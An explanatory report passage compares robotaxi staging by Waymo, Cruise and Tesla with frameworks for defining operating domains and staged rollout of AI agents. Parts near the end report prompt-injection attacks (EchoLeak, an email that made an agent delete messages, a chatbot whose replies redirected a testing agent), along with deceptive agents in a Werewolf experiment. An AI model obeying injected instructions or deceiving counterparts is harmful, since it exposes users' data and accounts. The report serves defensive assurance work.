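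Freeway construction zones caused the most serious setback. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases of cars driving past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on two days in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. In some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistakes, so twelve of the thirteen cases happened on two days.

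Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming it on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

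Waymo also paused freeway rides in the other states and resumed testing there with specialists behind the wheel. City service continued. This is an advantage of a domain with separable parts, since the regulator could withdraw the failing part and leave the rest. But the earlier stages had not revealed the problem. Waymo had driven millions of freeway miles before the launch, and the first recall had supposedly fixed the fault.

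Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus and construction-zone faults, so these faults hardly affect its crash statistics. The lack of collisions was partly luck, because a car could have killed a worker in the closed lane.

### Cruise and the hard city first

Cruise made San Francisco its first market. Its co-founder Kyle Vogt argued in 2017 that cars there encountered construction, emergency vehicles and other difficulties far more often than in the Phoenix suburbs, so the company learned more from each mile. If difficult situations are 20 times as common in one city as in another, a company can encounter the same number in a twentieth of the distance. A car that can handle San Francisco may also need little extra work to drive somewhere simpler.

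The argument is strong, but it mainly supports testing in a hard city with a trained driver in the car. A company can do that and still launch its driverless service somewhere easier. Cruise also staged its deployment, though from a harder starting point. It limited its first paid driverless rides to part of San Francisco, at night and at no more than 30 miles per hour.

Cruise lost its permits for driverless service and testing after the collision of October 2023, which ended the experiment without showing whether the choice of city was wrong. In that collision, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which could also happen in a suburb, and the DMV's complaint was partly about what Cruise had told it. The crash data don't help much either. IIHS found 50 Cruise crashes that a person would probably have reported, but the company didn't publish its mileage, so nobody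 could calculate a comparable rate.

### Tesla and supervision almost everywhere

Tesla sold customers a system they could use on most roads if they supervised it. In principle, this gives the company experience of far more places than a small fleet could visit, and customers pay for the cars. Tesla wants to train a single AI system to drive virtually anywhere, without detailed maps of each city. According to Axios, many people in the industry expect this to be cheaper and more efficient, provided there is enough training data. If it works, adding a city should take little effort.

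The human supervisor is the weak point of driver-assistance systems. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. After investigating, the US National Transportation Safety Board asked Tesla and other makers in 2017 to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and it repeated the request after later crashes. The board can recommend changes but not order them. Tesla argued that such limits didn't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

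That is consistent with SAE's division of responsibility, but it depends on the driver paying attention. IIHS warns that supervision is monotonous and that many drivers trust these systems too much. Better software can make drivers less attentive. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of them, so one gets through every million miles. If the software improves tenfold but drivers relax and catch only 90%, one mistake still gets through every million miles. Removing the driver in the first case would make uncaught mistakes 100 times as frequent.

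Tesla accepted geographic limits when it started its robotaxi service, although its chief executive, Elon Musk, had once mocked companies that kept their cars inside a mapped boundary, or geofence. In May 2025, he said Tesla would use only the parts of Austin it considered safest and would route cars around intersections it wasn't confident about. The first cars also had a Tesla employee on board. So even with its wide experience of supervised driving, Tesla could not skip the restricted stage, though that experience may still help it expand faster.

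It is too early to tell. By July 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 380,000 miles without supervision, according to Electrek. At the average human crash rate in IIHS's study, drivers would have about 1.5 reportable crashes over that distance, and roughly a one-in-five chance of having none. Even a crash-free record would therefore be weak evidence that the cars were safer than people. Waymo has driven about 700 times as far, but it began years earlier and uses more types of sensor, so its lead can't be attributed to the order of deployment alone.

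## What is the operating domain of a software agent?

Waymo and Tesla knew their systems would be used for driving, but a company that trains a general-purpose language model may not know whether its customers will use it to tutor a child, summarise a contract or operate other software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that nobody can properly assess the risk of such a model because it has too many possible uses, each with its own harms. She pointed out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. She proposed giving AI systems an ODD and assessing each intended use separately.

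*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a test that doesn't rate a model's safety "in general", because the same model may behave differently and need to meet different requirements depending on how, where and for whom it is deployed.

Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: application, users, vector, protected characteristics and assets. For an agent that handles a company's supplier invoices, the application is finance. The users include the clerks who rely on it and the people whose data it reads, and Khlaaf wants developers to specify the exact role of any human overseer. The vector is the route harm could take to enter or spread, such as an emailed PDF. Protected characteristics, such as disability or national origin, matter if the agent handles some people's names worse than others'. The assets are what the company could lose, including money and data.

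This list is useful for finding risks, but much of it doesn't describe a boundary. A car can leave its domain when daylight ends, but an agent can't leave "money" or "national origin", so a monitor would have nothing to check. Khlaaf also doesn't say how to estimate the likelihood of each harm. Several proposals from 2026 aim for descriptions that a test could contradict.

### A claim that a test can contradict

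*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent that a bank deploys. Hsu is a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks in the United States. The document, still a working draft, covers one deployment, meaning a particular model version with its surrounding software, tools, credentials and environment. Two copies of the same product count as separate deployments if one has read-only access in a test environment and the other has access to live accounts.

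For a deployment D, the profile claims reliability only within this scope:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

| Part | What it states | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| **T, autonomy tier** | How much the agent does alone, and who takes over when it can't continue | Approval logs show that people accept its proposals by reflex |
| **O, operational design domain** | The use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure | The agent carries on after leaving the domain |
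| **A⁺ and A⁻, permitted and prohibited action classes** | What the agent may and may not do | Its credentials allow a class of action outside A⁺ |
| **C, control envelope** | The safeguards around it, such as spending caps and logs | A documented safeguard is missing from the running system |

The tiers resemble SAE's levels. A T0 agent only reads or suggests, and a T1 agent helps with single actions that a person starts. A T2 agent carries out a task with several steps, but a person approves every material action. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure. A T4 agent acts without approval inside limits that software enforces, and must bring itself to a safe state if something goes wrong.

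Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Reading and analysing come first, followed by drafts, recommendations and changes to internal records. Messages to outsiders are harder to take back, and payments and regulatory filings are irreversible. The second-to-last class is changing access rights or infrastructure, and the last is creating or delegating to other agents. Both can extend what the agent can do. On this scale alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads poses less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click.

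The permitted set works like a restrictive ODD, since any class of actions it leaves out is forbidden. The prohibited set therefore doesn't change the boundary, but testers can use it to decide which actions to try to provoke.

The draft gives the example of an agent that handles problem payments at a bank. It works at T2 and may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but may not move funds or contact anyone outside the bank. If it tries to move funds, the bank's software blocks the call and logs it. The claim about permitted actions still holds, because the agent's credentials never allowed the payment. But a profile can also set floors, which are conditions the agent must meet regardless of its average results. For an agent that investigates financial crime, one floor is that it never even attempts a prohibited filing.

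A profile lasts for a fixed period (one month in the draft's worked examples) or until a material change, such as a new model or tool. The evidence for it can range from the bank's own statement to tests by an independent assessor.

### Autonomy that changes with conditions

A deployment's tier stays the same until someone reclassifies it. But in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) want an agent's freedom to vary from moment to moment. They define the ODD as a certified subset of the states the world could be in during deployment. Its five dimensions are the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, context such as the time of day, governance (who has authorised what), and social norms such as privacy.

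Inside that subset, a second object determines how much the agent may do:

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

Here ŵ is the system's estimate of the current state of the world, L is the autonomy level, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is how long the agent may run before a checkpoint. Suppose an invoice agent's list of approved suppliers is a day out of date. The company could let the agent keep reading invoices but not record them, and require a check after every 10 invoices instead of every 100.

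Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care robot told to visit three rooms. One layer of software checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules before the robot observes its surroundings. The operational layer then compares those surroundings with the ODD. It blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way in the room, and allows another through a dim corridor at limited speed. A third layer controls the robot's movements to prevent collisions. The design is called assume-guarantee because each layer relies on what the previous one guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single filter could do all three jobs, because the information for each becomes available at a different time.

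If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three hold is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. If each probability is 0.99, that chance is at least 0.97, even if the layers tend to fail together. But Bensalem and colleagues admit that measuring these probabilities remains an open problem. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply, and each new model requires new measurements. It is also unclear what the third layer would do in an office, where there is no robot arm whose force it could limit. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is a spending cap that software checks as each payment goes out.

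### Starting from permissions

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) begins with what the agent may do. It defines the operational envelope as the tuple ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩, for permissions, subject areas, safety properties, regulations and autonomy level. In its example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag transactions, file two kinds of report and refer cases to a person, but may not approve loans or make trades. Its subject areas include customer identity and sanctions. One safety property is that it never tells people it has reported them. Every step in the agent's record must comply with the envelope.

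The approach is practical because Tuan and Sanyal derive the permissions from records companies already keep of what each employee may approve. But the limits have to be in the credentials and the surrounding software. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent told to act as a research analyst may still be able to place an order, because a role in a prompt influences its behaviour but doesn't enforce limits.

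Tuan and Sanyal also tested whether a language model could write test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules. On average, a set of 30 scenarios written this way covered 48.3% of a checklist of regulations, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on invented user types. The lead over a plain prompt that gave only the role and industry was not statistically significant. The best method reached about half of the 95% coverage that Tuan and Sanyal require for a certificate.

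The certificate has another weakness. An agent gets automatic approval if it passes at least 95% of its scenarios, so it could tip off a suspect in five scenarios out of a hundred and still qualify, although the envelope forbids even one such disclosure. Hsu and colleagues' floors would catch these failures.

### A domain for an invoice agent

The table defines the operating domain of a hypothetical agent that checks supplier invoices and drafts entries for a clerk to approve, but doesn't make payments. Its main task is the three-way match, which means comparing what the company ordered, what arrived and what the supplier billed. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, also covers this task. Anything the table doesn't list is outside the domain.

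| Line | Inside the domain | Test | Result that would falsify the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Systems** | Read-only access to the invoice inbox, orders, delivery records and supplier register; write access to draft entries | Use the agent's credentials to open payroll records | They open |
| **Document types** | PDF invoices that quote an order number | Send a credit note laid out like an invoice | The agent drafts it as a bill |
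| **Counterparties** | Registered suppliers whose bank details match the register | Send a registered supplier's invoice with a new bank account | The agent drafts an entry |
| **Amounts** | Up to €10,000 per invoice and €25,000 per supplier per week | Send three €9,000 invoices from one supplier in a week | The agent drafts all three |
| **Languages** | English and German text; supplier names with any accents | Send an English invoice with payment terms in Polish | The agent drafts an entry |
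| **Tools** | Read a document, search records, calculate, save a draft | Ask the agent to email a supplier for a missing order number | An email goes out |
| **Stopping** | If a check fails or a system doesn't answer, save no draft, log the reason and pass the invoice to a clerk | Disconnect the delivery records halfway through an invoice | The agent saves a draft |

Some of these tests check the agent's credentials and others check its judgement. Testers can find out whether the credentials give access to the payroll records without running the model, and one attempt is enough until someone changes the access rights. To test whether the agent recognises credit notes, they would need many varied examples, because an agent that recognises one may miss the next.

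The amounts line has a weekly limit because a fraudster could split a large bill into several small ones. Testers should take the limits from current policy, not from the agent's own instructions, which may be out of date. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a $45,000 invoice using a written procedure that treats anything under $50,000 as routine. Current policy requires the procurement department to review anything above $25,000, so the agent misses the review even though it follows its procedure correctly. The supplier's record has a field showing that a review is necessary, but the agent ignores it because the procedure doesn't mention it.

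The languages line includes names because text in an approved language can contain names from anywhere. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent that compared customers with a United Nations sanctions list but did not affect real decisions. It missed two matches because a faulty rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names.

The stopping line is this agent's version of a minimal risk condition. An unprocessed invoice in a clerk's queue usually does little harm, much less than a car stopped in traffic. But if the delivery records go offline at the end of the month, hundreds of invoices may reach the same few clerks at once, much as Waymo's remote assistants got too many requests during the power cut.

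In Hsu and colleagues' terms, this is a T2 agent because a clerk approves each draft. If the clerk approves 300 drafts a day, spending a minute on each takes five hours. If the typical approval time in the log is four seconds, all 300 take only 20 minutes, and the clerk is probably not reading them. The agent then belongs at T3, whatever the company's policy states. To check whether the clerk is reading the drafts, Hsu and colleagues suggest planting harmless but incorrect ones and counting how many the clerk catches.

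An agent's operating domain can also depend on the other agents it works with. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a system that divides work among separate agents, including one that validates invoices and another that executes payments. If a payment agent automatically paid whatever the invoice agent drafted, the invoice agent's drafts would trigger payments even though it had no payment tool. Hsu and colleagues therefore want companies to profile such a group of agents as a whole.

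A complete domain doesn't show that the agent does the job well. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on accounting tasks. The best met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average, and no model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts. Newer models have come out since those tests in July, but a company would have to measure how well they do on its own invoices.

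Specifying the domain can also be hard because the rules may be unwritten and known only to certain people. In one task from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an AI system has to build an invoice checker and must question the customer to learn the rule for which invoices need a person's attention.

### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Unlike a car's steering and brakes, an agent's tools help determine what its environment is. An email tool gives the invoice agent a new way to act and may also bring in messages from strangers. This may be why the three proposals put permissions in different places. Hsu and colleagues separate them from the ODD, Bensalem and colleagues put them in the autonomy envelope, and Tuan and Sanyal start with them. A company deploying an agent also has more control over its environment than a carmaker, who can't remove rain from a city. If the company removes the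 payment tool, the model's mistakes can't lead to a payment unless the agent finds another way to make one.

It is harder to set limits on language than on weather, because rain can be measured in millimetres per hour but there is no such unit for how unusual an email is. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes a rare case with a clear limit. A model tracks coin flips described in a text, and its domain is any text with at most two flips. A program could count the flips in simply worded texts, but it could not check whether a supplier's letter is "a normal payment query".

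The boundary of a software agent's operating domain is hard to derive from data. Christensen and colleagues judge a new situation by its distance from recorded ones, which works for altitude and wind speed. But "pay this invoice" and "do not pay this invoice" differ by only two words and mean opposite things. Bensalem and colleagues note that nobody has yet developed a suitable measure of distance for the meanings that language models handle.

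The task may also be open. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts agents that have a fixed set of tasks, such as changing airline reservations, with general-purpose agents such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet. The invoice agent has a fixed set of tasks, so its owner can write a table like the one above. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "prepare for a business trip". Nobody can fully specify that task in advance, because it depends on the traveller, the company's rules and the available flights.

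Park treats a software agent's operating domain as a job description that states the agent's mission, the systems it works with, its authority, the reference material it should use and how someone will check the result. The agent combines each request with this description to write a detailed specification just before acting. This should reduce guesswork, but testers can't examine those specifications in advance. They can test the fixed limits, such as a ban on booking without the traveller's approval, and how well the agent writes specifications for sample requests.

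An agent can also change without anyone updating it. Tuan and Sanyal's certificate becomes invalid if the code, the model or the description of the industry changes. But an agent with a memory may behave differently after a month of work even if all three stay the same. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that such changes don't trigger new tests under current practice.

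### When an opponent shapes the domain

In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a project in which AI agents will support command and control (the direction of military forces) by scanning intelligence and operational systems and presenting options to commanders. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether they could support confidence in such agents. They consider borrowing the ODD from driving, but doubt that it transfers easily, because a military operating space is contested and hard to describe in the way that weather, road type and speed describe a driving domain fairly well.

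*"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) includes the enemy among the conditions in a military agent's operational design domain (ODD), along with terrain, weather and civilians. Unlike the weather, an enemy can adapt to the agent's ODD. Suppose a commander trusts an agent only when three sensors agree. An opponent who learns this can try to deceive all three, or jam one so that the agent stops working at a critical moment.

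Invoice fraudsters also adapt, so the difference is partly one of degree. A company can protect itself by defining the domain by things it controls, such as credentials and spending caps, and relying less on what a normal invoice looks like. This works less well for military planning, where the same permission can cover both a trivial action and a disastrous one. Richard and colleagues describe a system that proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area. The other moves a unit that protects the main force, which would leave that force without cover an hour before it goes into action. A tester who sorts actions by type would class both as "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one.

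Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support broad claims about a military agent, but might support narrower ones as the methods mature. A military could then trust an agent in a specific role, such as advising or planning, under stated assumptions. Testers would judge the agent's whole sequence of steps instead of only its final answer, and software would check the most serious actions against explicit rules before they take effect. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and relied mainly on reasoning about published methods. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps.

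### A ceiling for a whole platform

Many companies now let employees build their own agents on a shared platform. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents this way, and that a platform at the payments company Stripe connects its agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. Such a platform is open because employees keep adding and changing agents, and each session may use different tools. A single operating domain for the whole platform would therefore be too broad to rule anything out.

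For the platform, they propose a different kind of claim, which sets out the most that any agent on it can do. No agent may exceed a stated autonomy tier without passing a stated check. Software makes certain classes of action unavailable, and no session can reach data outside its authorised context. The platform also keeps a permanent record of what each session was able to do. Each agent still has its own profile, which builds on the platform's.

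A platform's claim that its agents will never take a certain action is false if even one agent takes it. Testing individual sessions can't rule that out, so most of the assurance has to come from the design of the software that grants access. If no agent ever receives credentials for the payment system, testers don't need to try every possible prompt to see whether one leads to a payment. But the platform-wide limit on access has to be loose enough for the agent that needs the most. If one agent needs to make payments, the platform can't promise that none will, and the other agents need tighter limits of their own. The platform-wide limit also doesn't show that an agent's work is correct.

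Sharing a platform also concentrates the risk. A faulty credential template could give thousands of agents too much access at once, and a breach of the ceiling would void all their profiles. Hsu and colleagues say nobody yet has a good method for testing so many agents against deliberate attacks. Some companies run agents among older systems and may be unable to list every tool an agent can reach. The draft recommends close scrutiny of any such agent, whatever tier its owner claims, and invites comments on whether the framework should accommodate these cases.

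## How are AI agents being staged by environment today?

A limit on a whole platform works because one company controls the software that every agent runs through. The company loses some of that control once its agents deal with agents from other companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) sorts deployments by how much control is left. The report was written at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government. Its scheme is the clearest so far for ordering agent deployments by openness.

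### Three tiers of governance

The tier depends on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents that follow shared rules, which the organisations negotiate or accept from an intermediary such as a marketplace. In an open environment, no central body sets rules, and an agent may lack information about who runs the agent it is dealing with.

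The invoice agent could work in all three. It might receive delivery records from another agent in the same company, use a shared marketplace to ask a supplier's agent about a bill, or answer an unknown agent that emails a bill from the open internet.

| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the rules** | The company | The participants or the marketplace | Nobody, though some agents follow voluntary standards |
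| **Why trust the other agent** | The company deployed it | The shared framework vouches for it | Only if the company can verify its claims |
| **What the company can test** | The whole system | Its own agent, or the whole system if everyone tests together | Its own agent against simulated strangers |
| **What it can do after a mistake** | Stop or correct any agent | Stop its own agent and use a dispute process | Stop its own agent |

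Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Meanwhile, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only once, at the start, and agrees to a price above the new one. Inside one company, somebody could cancel the order, but here the seller has a deal, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have prevented this by making the agent check its limit again before committing. The marketplace could also have added a cooling-off period.

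Testing gets harder for a similar reason. No participant in a marketplace can inspect the other companies' agents or copy them into its own test environment. Without joint tests, a company can build stand-ins, perhaps from copies of its own agent, but these are less realistic. For example, a copy of a polite purchasing agent may never try the tricks a real seller's agent would.

Each tier keeps the risks of the previous one. But the scheme covers failures between agents and not failures of a single agent, so it can make some deployments look more closed than they are. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. An outsider could send a specially written email that might make the assistant expose sensitive data, without the user clicking on anything. A company would be vulnerable to such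 an email even if it owned every agent it used.

### Two designs for open environments

An organisation deploying an agent in an open environment has two options, which Reid and colleagues call polar opposites. It can restrict the agent to a few tools, a narrow goal and a fixed procedure, or it can deploy a general-purpose agent that relies on voluntary shared standards to find other agents and check their claims.

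The first design suits simple jobs that involve many strangers, such as extracting data from claim forms or answering questions about a shop's products. It makes the agent less useful, but also limits what a successful attacker can do. Testers play a hostile customer in one test, and in another they take the place of the agent's model and try to get past the agent's restrictions. The second test shows what could happen if an attacker took over the model completely, so its result doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

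The general-purpose design keeps more of the agent's abilities but depends on still-immature infrastructure, such as identity registries and reputation systems. Reputation is especially easy to fake if one operator can create many agents that rate one another highly. Payment systems are more developed. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things and shows the shop and the banks that an agent made the purchase. This establishes who authorised the payment, but not whether the agent chose well or the seller was honest.

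Agents that follow shared standards still need defences. Reid and colleagues recommend that any agent in an open environment treat the other party as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems. They cite an experiment based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Agents playing the deceivers won 70% of the time, although the game is roughly even for competent human players. For general-purpose agents, they suggest capping how much is at stake with an unknown party, limiting how fast the agent can act, and treating anything a remote tool returns as untrusted.

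### What lets an agent move up

The three tiers describe where an agent works but don't specify what evidence should be required to move it from one to the next. Software teams often use release gates for this purpose. They first run the agent offline on recorded tasks. If it does well enough, they move it to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can use realistic tools without affecting real customers. They then give it a small share of live work and increase the share if it continues to do well.

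Giving an agent a small share of live tasks limits the damage it can do while evidence builds up, as Waymo's mileage caps do. Suppose an agent has completed 300 sandbox tasks without a failure, and the company then gives it 1% of users' 100,000 daily tasks. After three days without a failure, it has completed 3,000 live tasks, and the upper bound on its failure rate, calculated by the rule of three, falls from 1% to 0.1%.

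Limited live traffic provides better evidence than sandbox testing because real users supply the tasks. But it may include few attackers, because they have little reason to study an agent that hardly anyone uses. It also won't reveal problems that appear only at full scale, such as the queue for Waymo's remote assistants during the San Francisco power cut.

Gates can also check how the agent reached its result. Qi and colleagues recommend measuring task completion along with rule violations, gaps in the agent's records and the success rate of attacks. An agent that pays the right invoice after opening a confidential file it didn't need would pass a test that measures only outcomes.

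Hsu and colleagues grade the evidence behind their profiles for bank agents. For a Level 1 (asserted) profile, software compares the bank's documents with the agent's settings and a named owner signs the result, but nobody runs the agent. For Level 2 (validated), the bank tests the agent in its own environment. For Level 3 (verified), a qualified outsider runs the tests and signs the report. If a policy allows only reading but the agent's credentials also allow writing, the Level 1 profile records the conflict, and the Level 2 tests then establish what the agent can actually do.

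A separate label shows that an independent assessor has also tested the agent in a shared reference environment, using hidden scenarios that change over time. This lets banks compare agents, but the test adds no assurance about how an agent behaves in a particular bank's systems.

These levels measure evidence, not how open the agent's environment is. A read-only agent in one office could reach Level 3 while an agent that deals with the public stays at Level 1. But the two kinds of staging can work together, because extending an agent to a new domain or giving it a more consequential class of action normally voids its profile. The bank then has to show again that the agent is reliable.

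### The World Economic Forum's and Singapore's frameworks

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) has three deployment levels much like Reid and colleagues' tiers: one organisation, several organisations on one platform, and several platforms with no central authority. Its gates follow the stages of a project, from designing the system, to preparing and deploying it, to monitoring and improving it, so a company could pass every gate without leaving the first level. At each gate, the team must complete the relevant parts of a written authorisation and get the required approvals.

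The World Economic Forum recommends starting with work where mistakes do little harm and people can reverse them. Staging agents this way can produce a different order from staging them by openness. A payroll agent may never deal with an outsider but could underpay every employee, while an agent that only recommends paint colours to the public can do little damage.

The playbook also has a rule for agents that call other agents. The second agent may use only the permissions that both of them have. Suppose an invoice agent may read invoices and save drafts, and a correspondence agent may read invoices and send emails. If the invoice agent calls the correspondence agent, the shared permission is:

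{read invoices, save drafts} ∩ {read invoices, send emails} = {read invoices}

The correspondence agent can't send an email on the invoice agent's behalf, so the invoice agent can't gain new powers by delegating to another agent. The drawback is that a company has to give the delegating agent permission for anything it may legitimately need to delegate.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends a gradual rollout in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It suggests that organisations control the rollout by starting with trained users, a short list of secure tools, or lower-risk internal systems. An organisation can then widen one of these limits while holding the others fixed, which makes it easier to find the cause of a new problem.

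In the January version of the framework, IMDA treated access to external systems as a factor in both the severity and the likelihood of harm. Such access can make harm more severe because the agent can leak data to outsiders or overload their systems, and more likely because the agent is easier to reach with prompt injections and other attacks.

Here is how the schemes compare:

| Scheme | What changes between steps | What allows the next step |
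|---|---|---|
| **Reid and colleagues' tiers** | Who governs the other agents | The organisation's own decision |
| **Release gates** | How real the tasks and consequences are | Good enough test results |
| **Hsu and colleagues' levels** | How strong and independent the evidence is | Tests by the bank, then by an outsider |
| **World Economic Forum's phases** | The stage of the project | A completed authorisation and approvals |
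| **IMDA's gradual rollout** | Users, tools and systems | The organisation's judgement, informed by monitoring |

None of them specifies a failure rate below which an agent may move from a closed environment to an open one. Waymo's managers also rely on judgement, but they can compare its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Few companies know how often their clerks approve fraudulent invoices, so they have no similar baseline for an agent that does the same work.

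### How organisations do it

In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found two common kinds of deployment. Internal agents get more freedom, on tasks such as coding and research where a person or a program can check the result. Agents that deal with the public get narrow jobs and strict limits. Few organisations deliberately connect agents across business functions, and it isn't yet clear what a highly autonomous public-facing agent would be good for. The sample was small, so it shows what some careful deployers do and may not be typical.

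GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds the government's digital services, has staged its coding agents in most of the ways IMDA suggests. It introduced two in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

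During that phase, GovTech set up central logging, and testers attacked its safeguards. Developers had to approve too many commands, so GovTech let them choose a sandbox, a tighter boundary within which the agent can run some commands without asking. The second phase, which was just beginning in May 2026, extends access to developers in other agencies and then to contractors. GovTech adds approved MCP connections one at a time, starting with the design tool Figma, and gives them to its own developers first.

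Singapore's government is doing something similar with AI Assistant Desk, a tool for office work. Some public officers were testing it in June 2026, before a wider release planned for later that year (Malay Mail, 2026). The government can block functions such as deleting files or emailing outsiders, and those controls stay in place if it replaces the underlying AI tools.

Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, placed tighter limits on an agent that answers outsiders' questions than on its 26 internal agents, which have access to as much company information as possible. It gave the public-facing agent a selected set of data, and employees checked each outside message before the agent saw it. The company expects to drop the checks as the agent improves. Until then, the checks keep out much of what makes the environment open, so the agent's record is little evidence of how it would handle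 unfiltered messages.

Sandbox tests can find problems before real users do. Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent tested other companies' chatbots for safety. A malicious chatbot could put instructions in its replies, and the agent sometimes followed them to arbitrary web addresses. Another agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, often included personal details that the application didn't need. A list of approved websites would help with the first problem but not the second, which didn't involve an attacker.

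### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic released a browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in stages. The agent can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to email and other accounts. In August 2025, Anthropic opened a pilot to 1,000 subscribers. It blocked the agent from some categories of sites, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. Users could control which other sites the agent could visit, and the agent asked for confirmation before risky actions such as purchases.

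Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the agent on 123 prompt-injection cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that the user had to delete messages for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking. With the safeguards, the success rate fell to 11.2%. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions hidden in a page's code, it fell from 35.7% to zero.

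In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, against an adaptive attacker allowed many attempts. The two tests used different attacks, so the fall from 11.2% to about 1% doesn't measure the improvement exactly, but a large improvement is likely because the second attacker was more persistent. Anthropic opened the agent to all subscribers on its most expensive individual plan in November, and to its other paid plans in December.

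A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer successful attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each user meets one attack a year:

Pilot: 1,000 users × 11.2% = 112 successful attacks

Wide release: 1,000,000 users × 1% = 10,000 successful attacks

Each user is 11 times safer after the wide release than in the pilot, but total harm is about 90 times as large. A wider release may also attract more attackers. Limiting the pilot to 1,000 people therefore did much to contain the harm while the agent was still easy to fool.

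### Project Vend

Project Vend tested an agent in a real business with small stakes. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices, looked for suppliers and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

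The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. The customers were Anthropic employees, who enjoyed testing the agent but could do only limited damage.

In a second phase, Anthropic gave the shop newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a second agent to act as chief executive. It also opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive agent helped less, since it was often as generous as the agent running the shop.

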